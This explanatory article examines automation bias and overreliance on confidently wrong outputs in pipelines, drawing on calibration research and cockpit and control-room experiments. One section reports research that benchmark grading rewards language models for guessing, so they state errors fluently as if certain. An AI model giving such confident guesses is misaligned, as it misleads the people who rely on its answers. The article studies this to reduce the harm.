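# Overreliance on confidently wrong model outputs in automated pipelines

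## How a confident error gets past the next step

Overreliance on automation means accepting a machine's output when, given the information and time available, one should have rejected or checked it. Researchers have studied it since the 1990s, at first among pilots and control-room operators. More recently, they have studied it among people and programs that act on the output of language models. The problem is hardest to manage when a wrong output looks exactly like a right one.

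A hypothetical company pays its suppliers in three steps. A model reads scanned invoices and writes each amount into a field, a second program adds up the week's amounts, and a manager looks at the total and approves the payment. One week a supplier sends an invoice for €1,250 with a smudge across the first digit, and the model writes €7,250. The second program correctly adds this to eleven other amounts and gets €48,310, which is €6,000 too much. Weekly totals usually fall between €40,000 and €50,000, so the manager sees nothing odd and approves the payment.

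An arrangement like this, in which each step uses the output of the one before, is a pipeline, and the point where one step's output becomes the next step's input is a handoff. The €7,250 is a confidently wrong output because it is incorrect and carries no sign of doubt. An answer also counts as confidently wrong if its stated confidence is higher than its chance of being right. Signs of doubt are easily lost at a handoff. The model may have given a "1" nearly the same probability as a "7", but the field it fills has room only for a number. Once that number has been added into a total, the manager would have to break down the total to find it.

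Verification means comparing an output with evidence that does not come from that output. The manager can do this by opening the scan or looking up the purchase order. Adding the twelve amounts again is not verification, however carefully the manager does it, because the second sum includes the same misread figure.

Researchers call what the manager did automation bias, which means using an automated cue, here a tidy total, as a substitute for looking for and weighing the available information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software for security flaws, follows the usual practice of dividing the resulting errors into commission and omission errors. Paying €7,250 because the program supplied that figure is a commission error, which means acting on an aid's wrong advice. If the second program also flagged duplicate invoices but missed one, a manager who paid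 the bill twice because no flag appeared would be making an omission error.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. A manager who opens one scan a month, when the model misreads one amount in fifty, is complacent even in a month when nothing goes wrong. The evidence suggests that complacency comes from workload rather than character. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The same manager may well open the scans on a quiet afternoon and skip them at the end of the quarter.

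Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically, which it calls automation bias. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed that duty for stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit-assessment tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. Under the same regulation, the duty applies to AI inside products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

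### When reliance is reasonable

Whether a manager has overrelied on the model depends on what the manager knew and could have found out in the time available, not on whether the payment turns out to be correct. Suppose the invoice is for €40, the model has misread one amount in ten thousand over three years, and the manager has two hundred invoices to clear before noon. Approving the invoice without opening the scan is sensible, even if the model has misread this one. Approving €7,250 without opening the scan is overreliance if the screen also shows three years of bills from the same supplier, all near €1,200, and the scan is one click away. It is still overreliance if the €7,250 turns out to be correct, though no money is lost.

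Experiments seldom capture harmless overreliance, where someone blindly accepts a correct answer, because it looks the same in the data as accepting the answer after checking it. Researchers mostly count how often people accept wrong answers. That count measures overreliance only if participants had the means to find the error, so it matters what else was on the screen.

People can also rely too little on automation, which human-factors researchers call disuse. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause it. If the duplicate flag goes off on every tenth invoice and is nearly always wrong, the manager will learn to ignore it even when it is right.

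### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

One fix is to have the model give a confidence level for each amount, so that the manager can open only the doubtful scans. Whether this works depends largely on calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The table gives invented results for two models that each read 1,000 amounts.

| Stated confidence | Amounts read | Right, calibrated model | Right, overconfident model |
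|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 55 (55%) |
| 80% | 200 | 160 (80%) | 136 (68%) |
| 95% | 400 | 380 (95%) | 328 (82%) |
| 99% | 300 | 297 (99%) | 264 (88%) |

If the manager opens every scan where the model's confidence is below 95%, 700 amounts go through without the manager opening their scans. Under this same rule, 23 of those amounts are wrong with the calibrated model and 108 with the overconfident one.

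*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, illustrates calibration with a weather forecaster. A minimal requirement is that the average forecast match the average frequency of rain. A stricter one is that it rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. A model that attaches 90% confidence to every amount and is right 90% of the time meets even the stricter requirement, but it doesn't help the manager choose which scans to open because every amount has the same score.

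### Why language models state errors fluently

Kalai and colleagues trace confident errors to the two stages of a language model's training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. They argue that this produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its error rate when it is used to judge whether statements are valid. The judge is tested on a collection of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors chosen at random. It calls a statement valid when the model assigns it a probability above a certain cutoff. The exact bound subtracts two terms from twice the judge's error rate. The first is small when a question has far more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and one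 right one. The second is small when the model is calibrated in a weak sense, which pretraining tends to bring about.

Where the facts follow no pattern, the judge can do little better than guess, so the bound implies a substantial error rate. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the result implies that a freshly pretrained model will give false answers on at least about 20% of birthdays. The authors asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for the birthday of Kalai, who is one of them, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

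The error with the smudged invoice is of a different kind, since the right figure was on the page. In a similar case, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and got 1. Unlike errors about unknown birthdays, errors of this sort go away with better models.

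A program with a database of known facts and a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else, would make no such errors. The paper attributes guessing instead to the second stage, post-training, when developers refine a model and measure it against benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. However small the chance, guessing never lowers the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, allowed some credit for admitting ignorance, though its scoring guide suggested that such an answer might rank below a fair one with invented details.

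The paper proposes adding a penalty for wrong answers to the instructions of existing tests. The instructions give a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), so a guess at 60% loses 0.6 points on average and a guess at 80% gains 0.2.

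The usual grading does give models an incentive to guess, and the count of benchmarks is easy to confirm. It is less clear how much of the problem this incentive explains, because Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether its confident errors fell. They do reprint a suggestive measurement that OpenAI made on GPT-4 in 2023. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and matched it less closely afterwards. Access to a search engine does not remove the incentive, since the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing firm.

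Readers can let a confident error through because they judge a model's answer as they would a person's. From a person, hesitation and vagueness are fair evidence of not knowing, and a specific, well-written answer usually took some knowledge to produce. A language model writes equally well whether or not it knows the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that bluffs also tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". Asking the model to explain itself may not help. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that explanations can increase overreliance, though they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task unaided.

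### How often strong models are wrong

By late 2026 the best models still fail on simple questions, though rarely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in families of four close variants, and when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Given several tries, they solved every family at least once, so they lacked consistency rather than ability. Much of a gap like this is to be expected, because four independent tries at 97% all succeed only about 89% of the time.

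These figures don't show how often models err in general, because the researchers wrote the original questions to be easy for people and then kept only those that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. For the invoice reader, the more relevant result may be that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

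Results on longer tasks are less stable. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), researchers had AI agents repeat the same tasks five times. Of 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time. Depending on the model, results changed between runs on 18% to 46% of tasks. A manager who sees the invoice reader get the amount right on one smudged scan therefore has little evidence that it can handle smudges.

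### What a check is worth

Checking everything is expensive, and at some error rate it stops making sense. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the checker detects or corrects. A check that costs k pays for itself when

p × L × c > k.

Suppose a misread amount costs a company €600 on average, and a clerk who opens the scan catches 80% of misreadings. Opening it takes four minutes, or €3 of the clerk's time. If the model misreads 2% of amounts, each check saves an average of 0.02 × €600 × 0.8 = €9.60, well above its cost. If the company then buys a better model that misreads 0.4%, each check saves only €1.92 on average. Checking 10,000 invoices would then cost €30,000 and prevent €19,200 of losses. The checks break even at an error rate of 0.625%, or one invoice in 160.

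So a manager who stops checking as the model improves may be justified on average, but this can still go wrong. The €600 is an average, and for an invoice on which a misreading would cost €6,000, the check is still worth €19.20 with the better model. That is a reason to open the scans of large invoices and skip those of small ones. The person who does the check may also not be the one who bears the loss. A clerk with a daily quota has to spend the four minutes, while the €600 comes out of someone else's budget.

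A harder problem is that the company learns p mainly by checking. Once the clerks stop checking, the estimate of 0.4% becomes less reliable over time, and nobody will notice if a supplier's new layout pushes p back up to 2%. Real companies seldom know these quantities to begin with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, finds that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how well current risk-management practices work.

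The catch rate also changes, because a clerk who finds an error every month reads differently from one who finds an error every hour. If the rate drops from 80% to 25%, a check on the old 2% model is worth €3, so the company would only break even by checking a model that clearly needs it. The usual performance figure can hide this drop entirely, as in this invented run of 1,000 invoices, all of which a clerk reviews.

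| | Misread by the model | Caught by the clerk | Catch rate | Paid wrongly | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 80 | 80% | 20 | 98.0% |
| New model | 20 | 5 | 25% | 15 | 98.5% |
| New model, after suppliers change their layout | 100 | 25 | 25% | 75 | 92.5% |

When the new model replaces the old one, final accuracy rises by half a point, but the clerk catches only one error in four, down from four in five. This does little harm until the layout changes, and then wrong payments increase fivefold.

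The company could not have spotted the problem from the clerk's own log, which records five catches but not whether there were five errors or twenty. To measure how well the clerk checks, the company can plant errors on purpose. It slips twenty invoices with false amounts into the queue, counts how many the clerk sends back, and removes the rest before payment. Planted errors can also be used to keep people checking. Another option is cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they accept advice. For instance, the clerk might have to type in the amount from the scan before seeing the model's figure. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that such procedures reduce overreliance, but they also raise k, because the clerk again does part of the model's job.

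### Adding a second checker

If one checker misses too much, the natural response is to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. Correlated errors are errors that two sources make on the same items more often than chance would produce. Let each checker miss a share p of the wrong amounts (p now stands for a miss rate), and let φ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when they always coincide. The share that both miss is

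p² + φ × p(1−p).

If two checkers each miss a wrong amount with probability p, and their misses have correlation φ, both miss it with probability p² + φp(1 − p). The first term is the probability that both would miss it if their misses were independent, and the second is the covariance of the misses. With p = 0.2, two independent checkers both miss 4% of the wrong amounts. With φ = 0.5 they both miss 12%, and with φ = 1 they both miss 20%, because the second checker catches nothing that the first one missed.

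Of the wrong amounts that the first checker lets through, the second misses p + φ(1−p), where p is the share each checker misses when working alone and φ is the correlation between their misses. If p is 20% and φ is 0.5, the second checker misses 60%, so a clerk who catches 80% of errors when working alone catches only 40% of the ones that get past the first checker. If misses were independent, the share of errors missed by every checker would soon become negligible as more checkers were added, but this does not hold when the checkers share a weakness.

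Two checkers often make the same mistake. Two copies of the same model will tend to misread a smudge on a scanned invoice as the same "7". A clerk may see a "7" there too, and researchers have measured this kind of overlap between human and model errors. The order of work can also introduce a correlation between checkers, because a second clerk who sees the first one's initials beside the amount has one more reason to accept it. Checking the purchase order is better than having someone else read the scan, because a smudge on the invoice doesn't affect what the company ordered.

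## Cockpit simulators: following an aid against accurate instruments

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick built a simulated flight task that gave participants an automated aid and a constant view of instruments they knew were always accurate. When the aid contradicted the instruments, participants followed the aid about two times in three.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, which funded the work, describes five studies, all with university students. In the first, 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of 8 minutes and 20 seconds. They used a joystick to keep a circle lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a coloured triangle, as if radioing their position. Their third task was to watch a set of gauges. When one entered its red zone,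 they had ten seconds to press the matching button, but if three entered the red at once, they had to press a reset button instead.

Half the students did the tasks with the instruments alone. The other half also had an aid, which announced events in a corner of the screen and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid might miss events or give faulty information, whereas the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and on six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Skitka therefore rated it 94% reliable in each respect.

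Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Any response, even pressing the wrong button, counted as noticing the event, so a miss meant the student did not react at all. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives. Only one of the 39 students in this analysis followed none of them, and nine (23.1%) followed all six. Students with the aid therefore caught 59% of the unannounced events and 35% of the false directives, although checking the right instrument would have exposed every one.

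Aviation Today, a trade publication, correctly reported this study's 65% figure in 2000 as the rate at which students followed false directives. Skitka's own discussion instead gives 65% as the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events, which is inconsistent with the group missing an average of 2.44 of the six.

### Why the aid still improved the total score

The aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. The table breaks these totals down. Skitka reported the first and last rows. The figures in between follow from her error counts, except for "about 6", which comes from subtraction.

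| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a false directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If people behaved the same way whatever the failure rate, the aid would stop improving the score at roughly 20 failures per 100 events. But people would probably check the gauges more if the aid failed that often. The score also weights every event equally, though in a real cockpit missing a position report matters much less than shutting down a working engine. An aid could therefore raise the score and still make flying more dangerous.

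In the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?*, the journal version of the study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) stated that unaided participants outperformed aided ones. They did so on the 12 events on which the aid failed, but not overall.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, which is evidence against the explanation that they made errors because they trusted it too much. On average, they thought that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were correct, when both figures were 94%. Someone who believes that an aid is wrong nearly one time in five, and that the gauges are never wrong, has good reason to check the gauges.

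Students also tended to make more errors if they believed that following the aid made their responses more accurate, or that the aid took over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map (correlations of 0.44 to 0.66). Those who estimated that the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds, so doubt may have helped individual students. (Skitka's text describes the opposite relation, but the correlations in her table are negative.) The students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have inferred their beliefs from what they had just done.

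The aid also did not free up attention for other work. Students who had it tracked the target no better than those who didn't, and they rated the session just as difficult. The task combined constant tracking with monitoring, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency under that kind of workload.

### A second person, a prompt and a warning

Airliners have two pilots, so Skitka's second study tested whether a partner would catch what one person missed. In the study, 144 students, 48 alone and 96 in pairs, flew four flights with the same kinds of task. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot was equally responsible for watching the instruments but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, in place of a real co-pilot's other duties.

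The study tested two further remedies at the same time. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive from the aid. The instructions before the flights came in three versions. Some crews were told they could check the aid against the instruments, and others were told they must. The rest were told they must check and also learned about omission and commission errors and how people come to make them.

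Only the lesson about errors significantly reduced commission errors. Crews who had this lesson followed an average of 2.59 of the six false directives, compared with 3.31 for those told only that they must check and 3.84 for those told that they could check. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second person had a significant effect. No remedy reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

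Accounts of this result conflict. In their 2000 journal article on the crew study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported that training reduced commission but not omission errors. According to another abstract, which covers students and professional pilots together, the training reduced the students' omission errors instead. The averages in the NASA report support the first account, which is also easier to explain, because a false directive gives people a cue to remember the warning and an event that the aid fails to announce does not.

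Crews who had learned about these errors still followed 43% of the false directives. They flew immediately after the lesson, so the study cannot show whether the benefit would have lasted a month.

The second person's failure to help is more surprising. Crews averaged 1.85 omission errors, so they missed about 31% of the six unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, or about 0.6 events out of six. A comparison of 48 pairs with 48 individuals could fail to detect a small benefit, but probably not one that large. Either the partners must have often missed the same events, or the co-pilots must have done little monitoring of their own.

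Both are plausible. The partners looked at the same aid, and the co-pilot had sums to do. People also tend to make less effort in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cited an earlier experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes and made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

### Failing to look or discounting the gauges

Someone who follows a false directive from the computer may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and given them too little weight. Making the gauges more prominent should help in the first case but will do little in the second.

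Skitka tried to separate the two with written scenarios that presented both kinds of evidence. In one, 70 students imagined they were flying an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges (90%, 80% or 50%) and the distance to the nearest airport.

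Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group did not favor the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equal. The average was −0.01 in a scenario about an overheating car (69 students) and 0.04 in one about a nuclear reactor (61 students). These averages should have been well above zero if people discounted gauges whenever a computer disagreed. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the flight task came mainly from failing to look at the instruments.

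The near-zero average in the engine scenario hid individual leanings. The scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33. A student at +0.33 had followed the computer in 12 of the 18 choices, and a student at −0.33 had followed the gauges in 12.

The car and reactor scenarios also pointed to a preference for action as another possible cause of commission errors. When one source called for action and the other indicated that students could carry on as normal, they tended to favour the first. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. In the car scenario, the preference appeared only when it was safe to stop. In the flight task, the aid's directives always called for action, while the gauges often indicated that none was needed. Some of the 3.92 errors may therefore reflect a preference for action rather than reliance on the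 aid.

The evidence that students failed to look at the instruments is indirect. The scenarios show that people can weigh a gauge sensibly when someone gives them the reading, tells them how reliable it is and allows them time to think. Students in the flight task had a joystick in one hand and ten seconds to respond. Nobody recorded where they looked, though later experiments in a simulated control room logged what operators checked.

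*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, discusses three explanations Mosier and Skitka had proposed for why people fail to look. People may be saving mental effort, treating the computer as an expert, or feeling less responsible for a job they share with it.

Dzindolet and colleagues also compared experiments that differed in when people saw the aid's answer. Students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. When they saw the aid's answer first, they were wrong on 27% of the photographs that the aid got wrong and on 13% of those it got right. In other experiments, students answered before seeing the aid's answer, then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own accuracy or for the aid's. Even among students who had learned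 that the aid did far better than they had, 81% chose their own accuracy.

Dzindolet and colleagues take this as evidence that people rely on an aid too much when they see its answer first, and too little when they don't. But the two results measure different things, since one is an error rate on individual pictures and the other is a single choice at the end about whose work to bet on. The gap between 27% and 13% would also exaggerate overreliance if the aid tended to fail on pictures that were hard for people too.

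### Airline pilots and a false engine fire

Students with ten minutes of practice might be expected to lean on an aid, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator experiment published in 1998. The pilots were trained on "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic displays have replaced most of the dials. According to Aviation Today, they flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots were preparing, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire.

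During the flight, the alerting system displayed a false message that an engine was on fire, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had heard a reminder of this rule that day but did not apply it.

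In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) recalled that pilots justified the shutdown by citing several indicators that they "remembered" confirming the fire, none of which had been present. Two-person crews in a later experiment had the same false memories. Mosier suggested that experience can work against pilots here because it leads them to see what they expect to see.

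The pilots' memories make it harder to determine whether they failed to look at the instruments or discounted what they saw. A pilot may have misread a normal reading as abnormal, or may never have looked and filled in the missing evidence later. A questionnaire can't show which happened. In either case, a pilot's sincere statement that the other signs confirmed the fire was not evidence that they had. The same caution applies to any process that relies on a reviewer's word that a check took place.

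The experimenters also tested whether holding pilots accountable for their performance would make them more careful, but it had no significant effect. In a later look at the results, they found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation had double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had earlier tested social accountability as a remedy on two groups and also framed their findings around people who felt accountable.

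The pilots' results only weakly support Mosier's interpretation that accountability encourages more analytical checking. The link between felt accountability and checking came from an unplanned comparison, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The experiment could show cause and effect only where the researchers imposed accountability, and there they found no significant effect. An airline therefore cannot count on changing what its pilots do by telling them they are responsible for verifying alerts.

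Equipment and time may matter more. Aviation Today cited a separate experiment in which 75% of crews with checklists that automatically sensed the aircraft's state shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists, possibly because a paper checklist requires pilots to look up each item on the instruments. In another study described by Mosier, pilots who faced conflicting indicators took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. That fits Skitka's view that people take contrary evidence seriously once they notice it. Under time pressure, though, the pilots searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

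The numbers from these experiments do not transfer directly to working cockpits. The pilot samples were small, and one false fire alarm is not enough to estimate how often the same pilot would be fooled. The students were not risking a real aircraft, which may have made them careless. On the other hand, their aid failed about once every five and a half minutes, far more often than certified avionics would, and people who rarely see a failure have even less reason to check the instruments. The students' instruments were also easy to read, while real cockpit displays can be ambiguous. Investigators of an Airbus A320 crash near Strasbourg in 1992 believed that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. In the mode that was active, the same "−33" on the control panel meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

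Pilots may also fail to check an aid's output when they are in real danger. Dzindolet and colleagues recount that in December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending towards Cali in Colombia typed part of a radio beacon's code into the flight computer. They chose the first beacon on the list it displayed, which was at Bogotá, several dozen miles behind them. The aircraft began to turn towards Bogotá and hit a mountain.

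## A simulated control room: recording what operators check

Skitka could only infer that students in the flight task had not looked at their gauges. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a task that records what operators check. In AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, the tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent values stay hidden until the operator clicks on them. Each reading then appears for ten seconds, and the computer logs the click.

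The simulated system normally runs itself, keeping oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. Now and then a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails. A red alarm comes on, and the operator has to work out what has broken and send the matching repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected part by hand. If the order was wrong, the alarm stays red. The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appears about twice a minute.

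An automated aid diagnoses each fault. Because every fault produces its own pattern of readings, the experimenters know in advance which readings would confirm or refute a diagnosis. The simplest faults take two readings to check, others take three or four, and the most complex take two readings and two test adjustments to the controls. The experimenters can compare these required checks with the click log to tell whether an operator opened the readings that contradicted a diagnosis before accepting it.

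### Opening the readings and accepting the wrong diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, reported two experiments with this task. In the first, 56 engineering students learned to diagnose faults by hand in a four-and-a-half-hour session, then returned on another day for the experiment. One group of 14 worked by hand. Three other groups of 14 had aids with different degrees of automation. The simplest aid gave only a diagnosis. Another added a list of actions, which the student had to carry out. The most automated aid carried out the actions itself once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters told the three groups with aids that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

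When the aids were right, students using them ordered the correct repair almost every time, compared with 91% of the time for students working by hand. After 18 correct diagnoses over two hours, the aids gave a wrong one. Six of the 14 students with the simplest aid followed the wrong diagnosis, as did seven of the 14 with the action list and five of the 14 with the most automated aid. Thirteen of the 14 students working by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not too hard to diagnose without an aid.

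The students made 93.5% of the necessary checks on the aid's correct diagnoses, and this share did not fall significantly over the two hours. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues regard as a sensible way to save effort. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the evidence they needed to reject it.

The log also recorded how long students spent on each reading. Those who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the values without taking them in, because someone who noticed the conflict and then sided with the aid would probably have slowed down too. Pace alone could not confirm this, so in the next experiment they asked the students what they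 had seen.

### Three routes to a commission error

The second experiment involved 88 engineering students, all with the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. The student then answered questions about which readings they had opened and how the critical values compared. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, their first report on the experiment, used the answers and the click log to separate three routes to the error:

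- **Incomplete checking.** Six students had not opened all the readings they needed to test the diagnosis.
- **Looking without taking in.** Four had opened every necessary reading but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- **Discounting contrary evidence.** One had opened the readings and reported them correctly, but followed the aid anyway and could give no clear reason.

Three of the four students who looked at the readings without taking them in said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. The flow had actually been much lower. Mosier's pilots had similarly "remembered" signs of an engine fire that never appeared. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, all but four could recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

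These counts are small, and the distinction between inattention and discounting relies on what students remembered. A student might have noticed the low flow, decided to trust the aid instead, and then misremembered the value. The experimenters also didn't track eye movements, so a student may have opened a reading without looking at it. But across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it, so an employer who audited checking by counting clicks would have passed them.

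The three routes need different remedies. If people skip checks, the designer can make checking quicker or mandatory, for instance by showing the necessary readings beside the diagnosis or locking the repair button until the operator has opened those readings. Effort seems to affect how often people check. In the first experiment, students made 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to adjust the controls.

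Locking the button would not have helped the students who had already opened everything but not taken it in. They needed a step that they could not complete without reading the value. One option is cognitive forcing, such as having the operator enter the nitrogen flow and what it implies before the diagnosis appears. The display could also highlight any value that conflicts with the diagnosis, although operators might then rely on the highlighting.

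Someone who discounts contrary evidence already knows that two sources conflict and has to decide which to believe. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter note that operators usually know only an aid's overall reliability, which doesn't help them much in deciding whether to follow it in a particular case. They studied a display that continually updated the aid's confidence in its own performance. In Skitka's written scenarios, students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, which suggests that people can use this kind of information. In the Berlin experiment, though, such a display would have addressed only one error in 11.

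### One failure compared with a run of successes

Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. Every student then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one that ended the session. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses in a row | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
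|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.5%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

All the students had heard before they started that the aid could be wrong and that they should always check it. They therefore seem to have learned something from experiencing one failure that they had not learned from the warning. The difference is barely statistically significant. It would not have been significant if one student in each column had decided the other way, making it eight against three.

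A longer run of successes did not significantly increase errors. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that two hours may be too short a test, because these effects develop over months and years in real workplaces.

Trust and checking also changed at different rates. In the longer sessions, students who experienced an early failure rated the aid as much less trustworthy, and their trust recovered only after about 20 correct diagnoses. Even as it recovered, they checked just as thoroughly, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who experienced no failure. Surveying operators about their trust in a system may therefore be a poor way to measure how thoroughly they check it.

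Manzey and colleagues conclude that the early failure kept checking high and so made errors less likely. Checking did stay high, but the evidence that the protection against errors lasted is weaker. Nearly all of the benefit came from the short sessions, where six students without an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis and none of the others did. In the long sessions, three students without an earlier failure followed it, as did two of the others. The groups are too small to show whether the protection lasts two hours.

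An earlier experiment suggests that experiencing a failure mainly protects people against failures of the same kind. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students on AutoCAMS and analysed the results of 23 of them. During training, one group experienced two faults for which the aid raised no alarm. The other group was told that the aid could fail but did not see it happen. In the session that followed, the aid gave nine correct alarms and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only been told about failures, 80% did not respond before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault, the rates were 22% and 18%. The students who had only been told about failures had apparently learned from the first miss what the others had learned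 in training.

The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. The aid had already missed two faults in that session, but most students still did not check its diagnosis properly. About 80% of those who followed it had checked incompletely. During the first nine faults, the students who went on to follow the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89% for those who caught the error.

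Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid's failures during training were wrong diagnoses. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. Training should therefore include failures of each function that operators will rely on, since trainees who have seen only missed alarms are unprepared for a wrong diagnosis.

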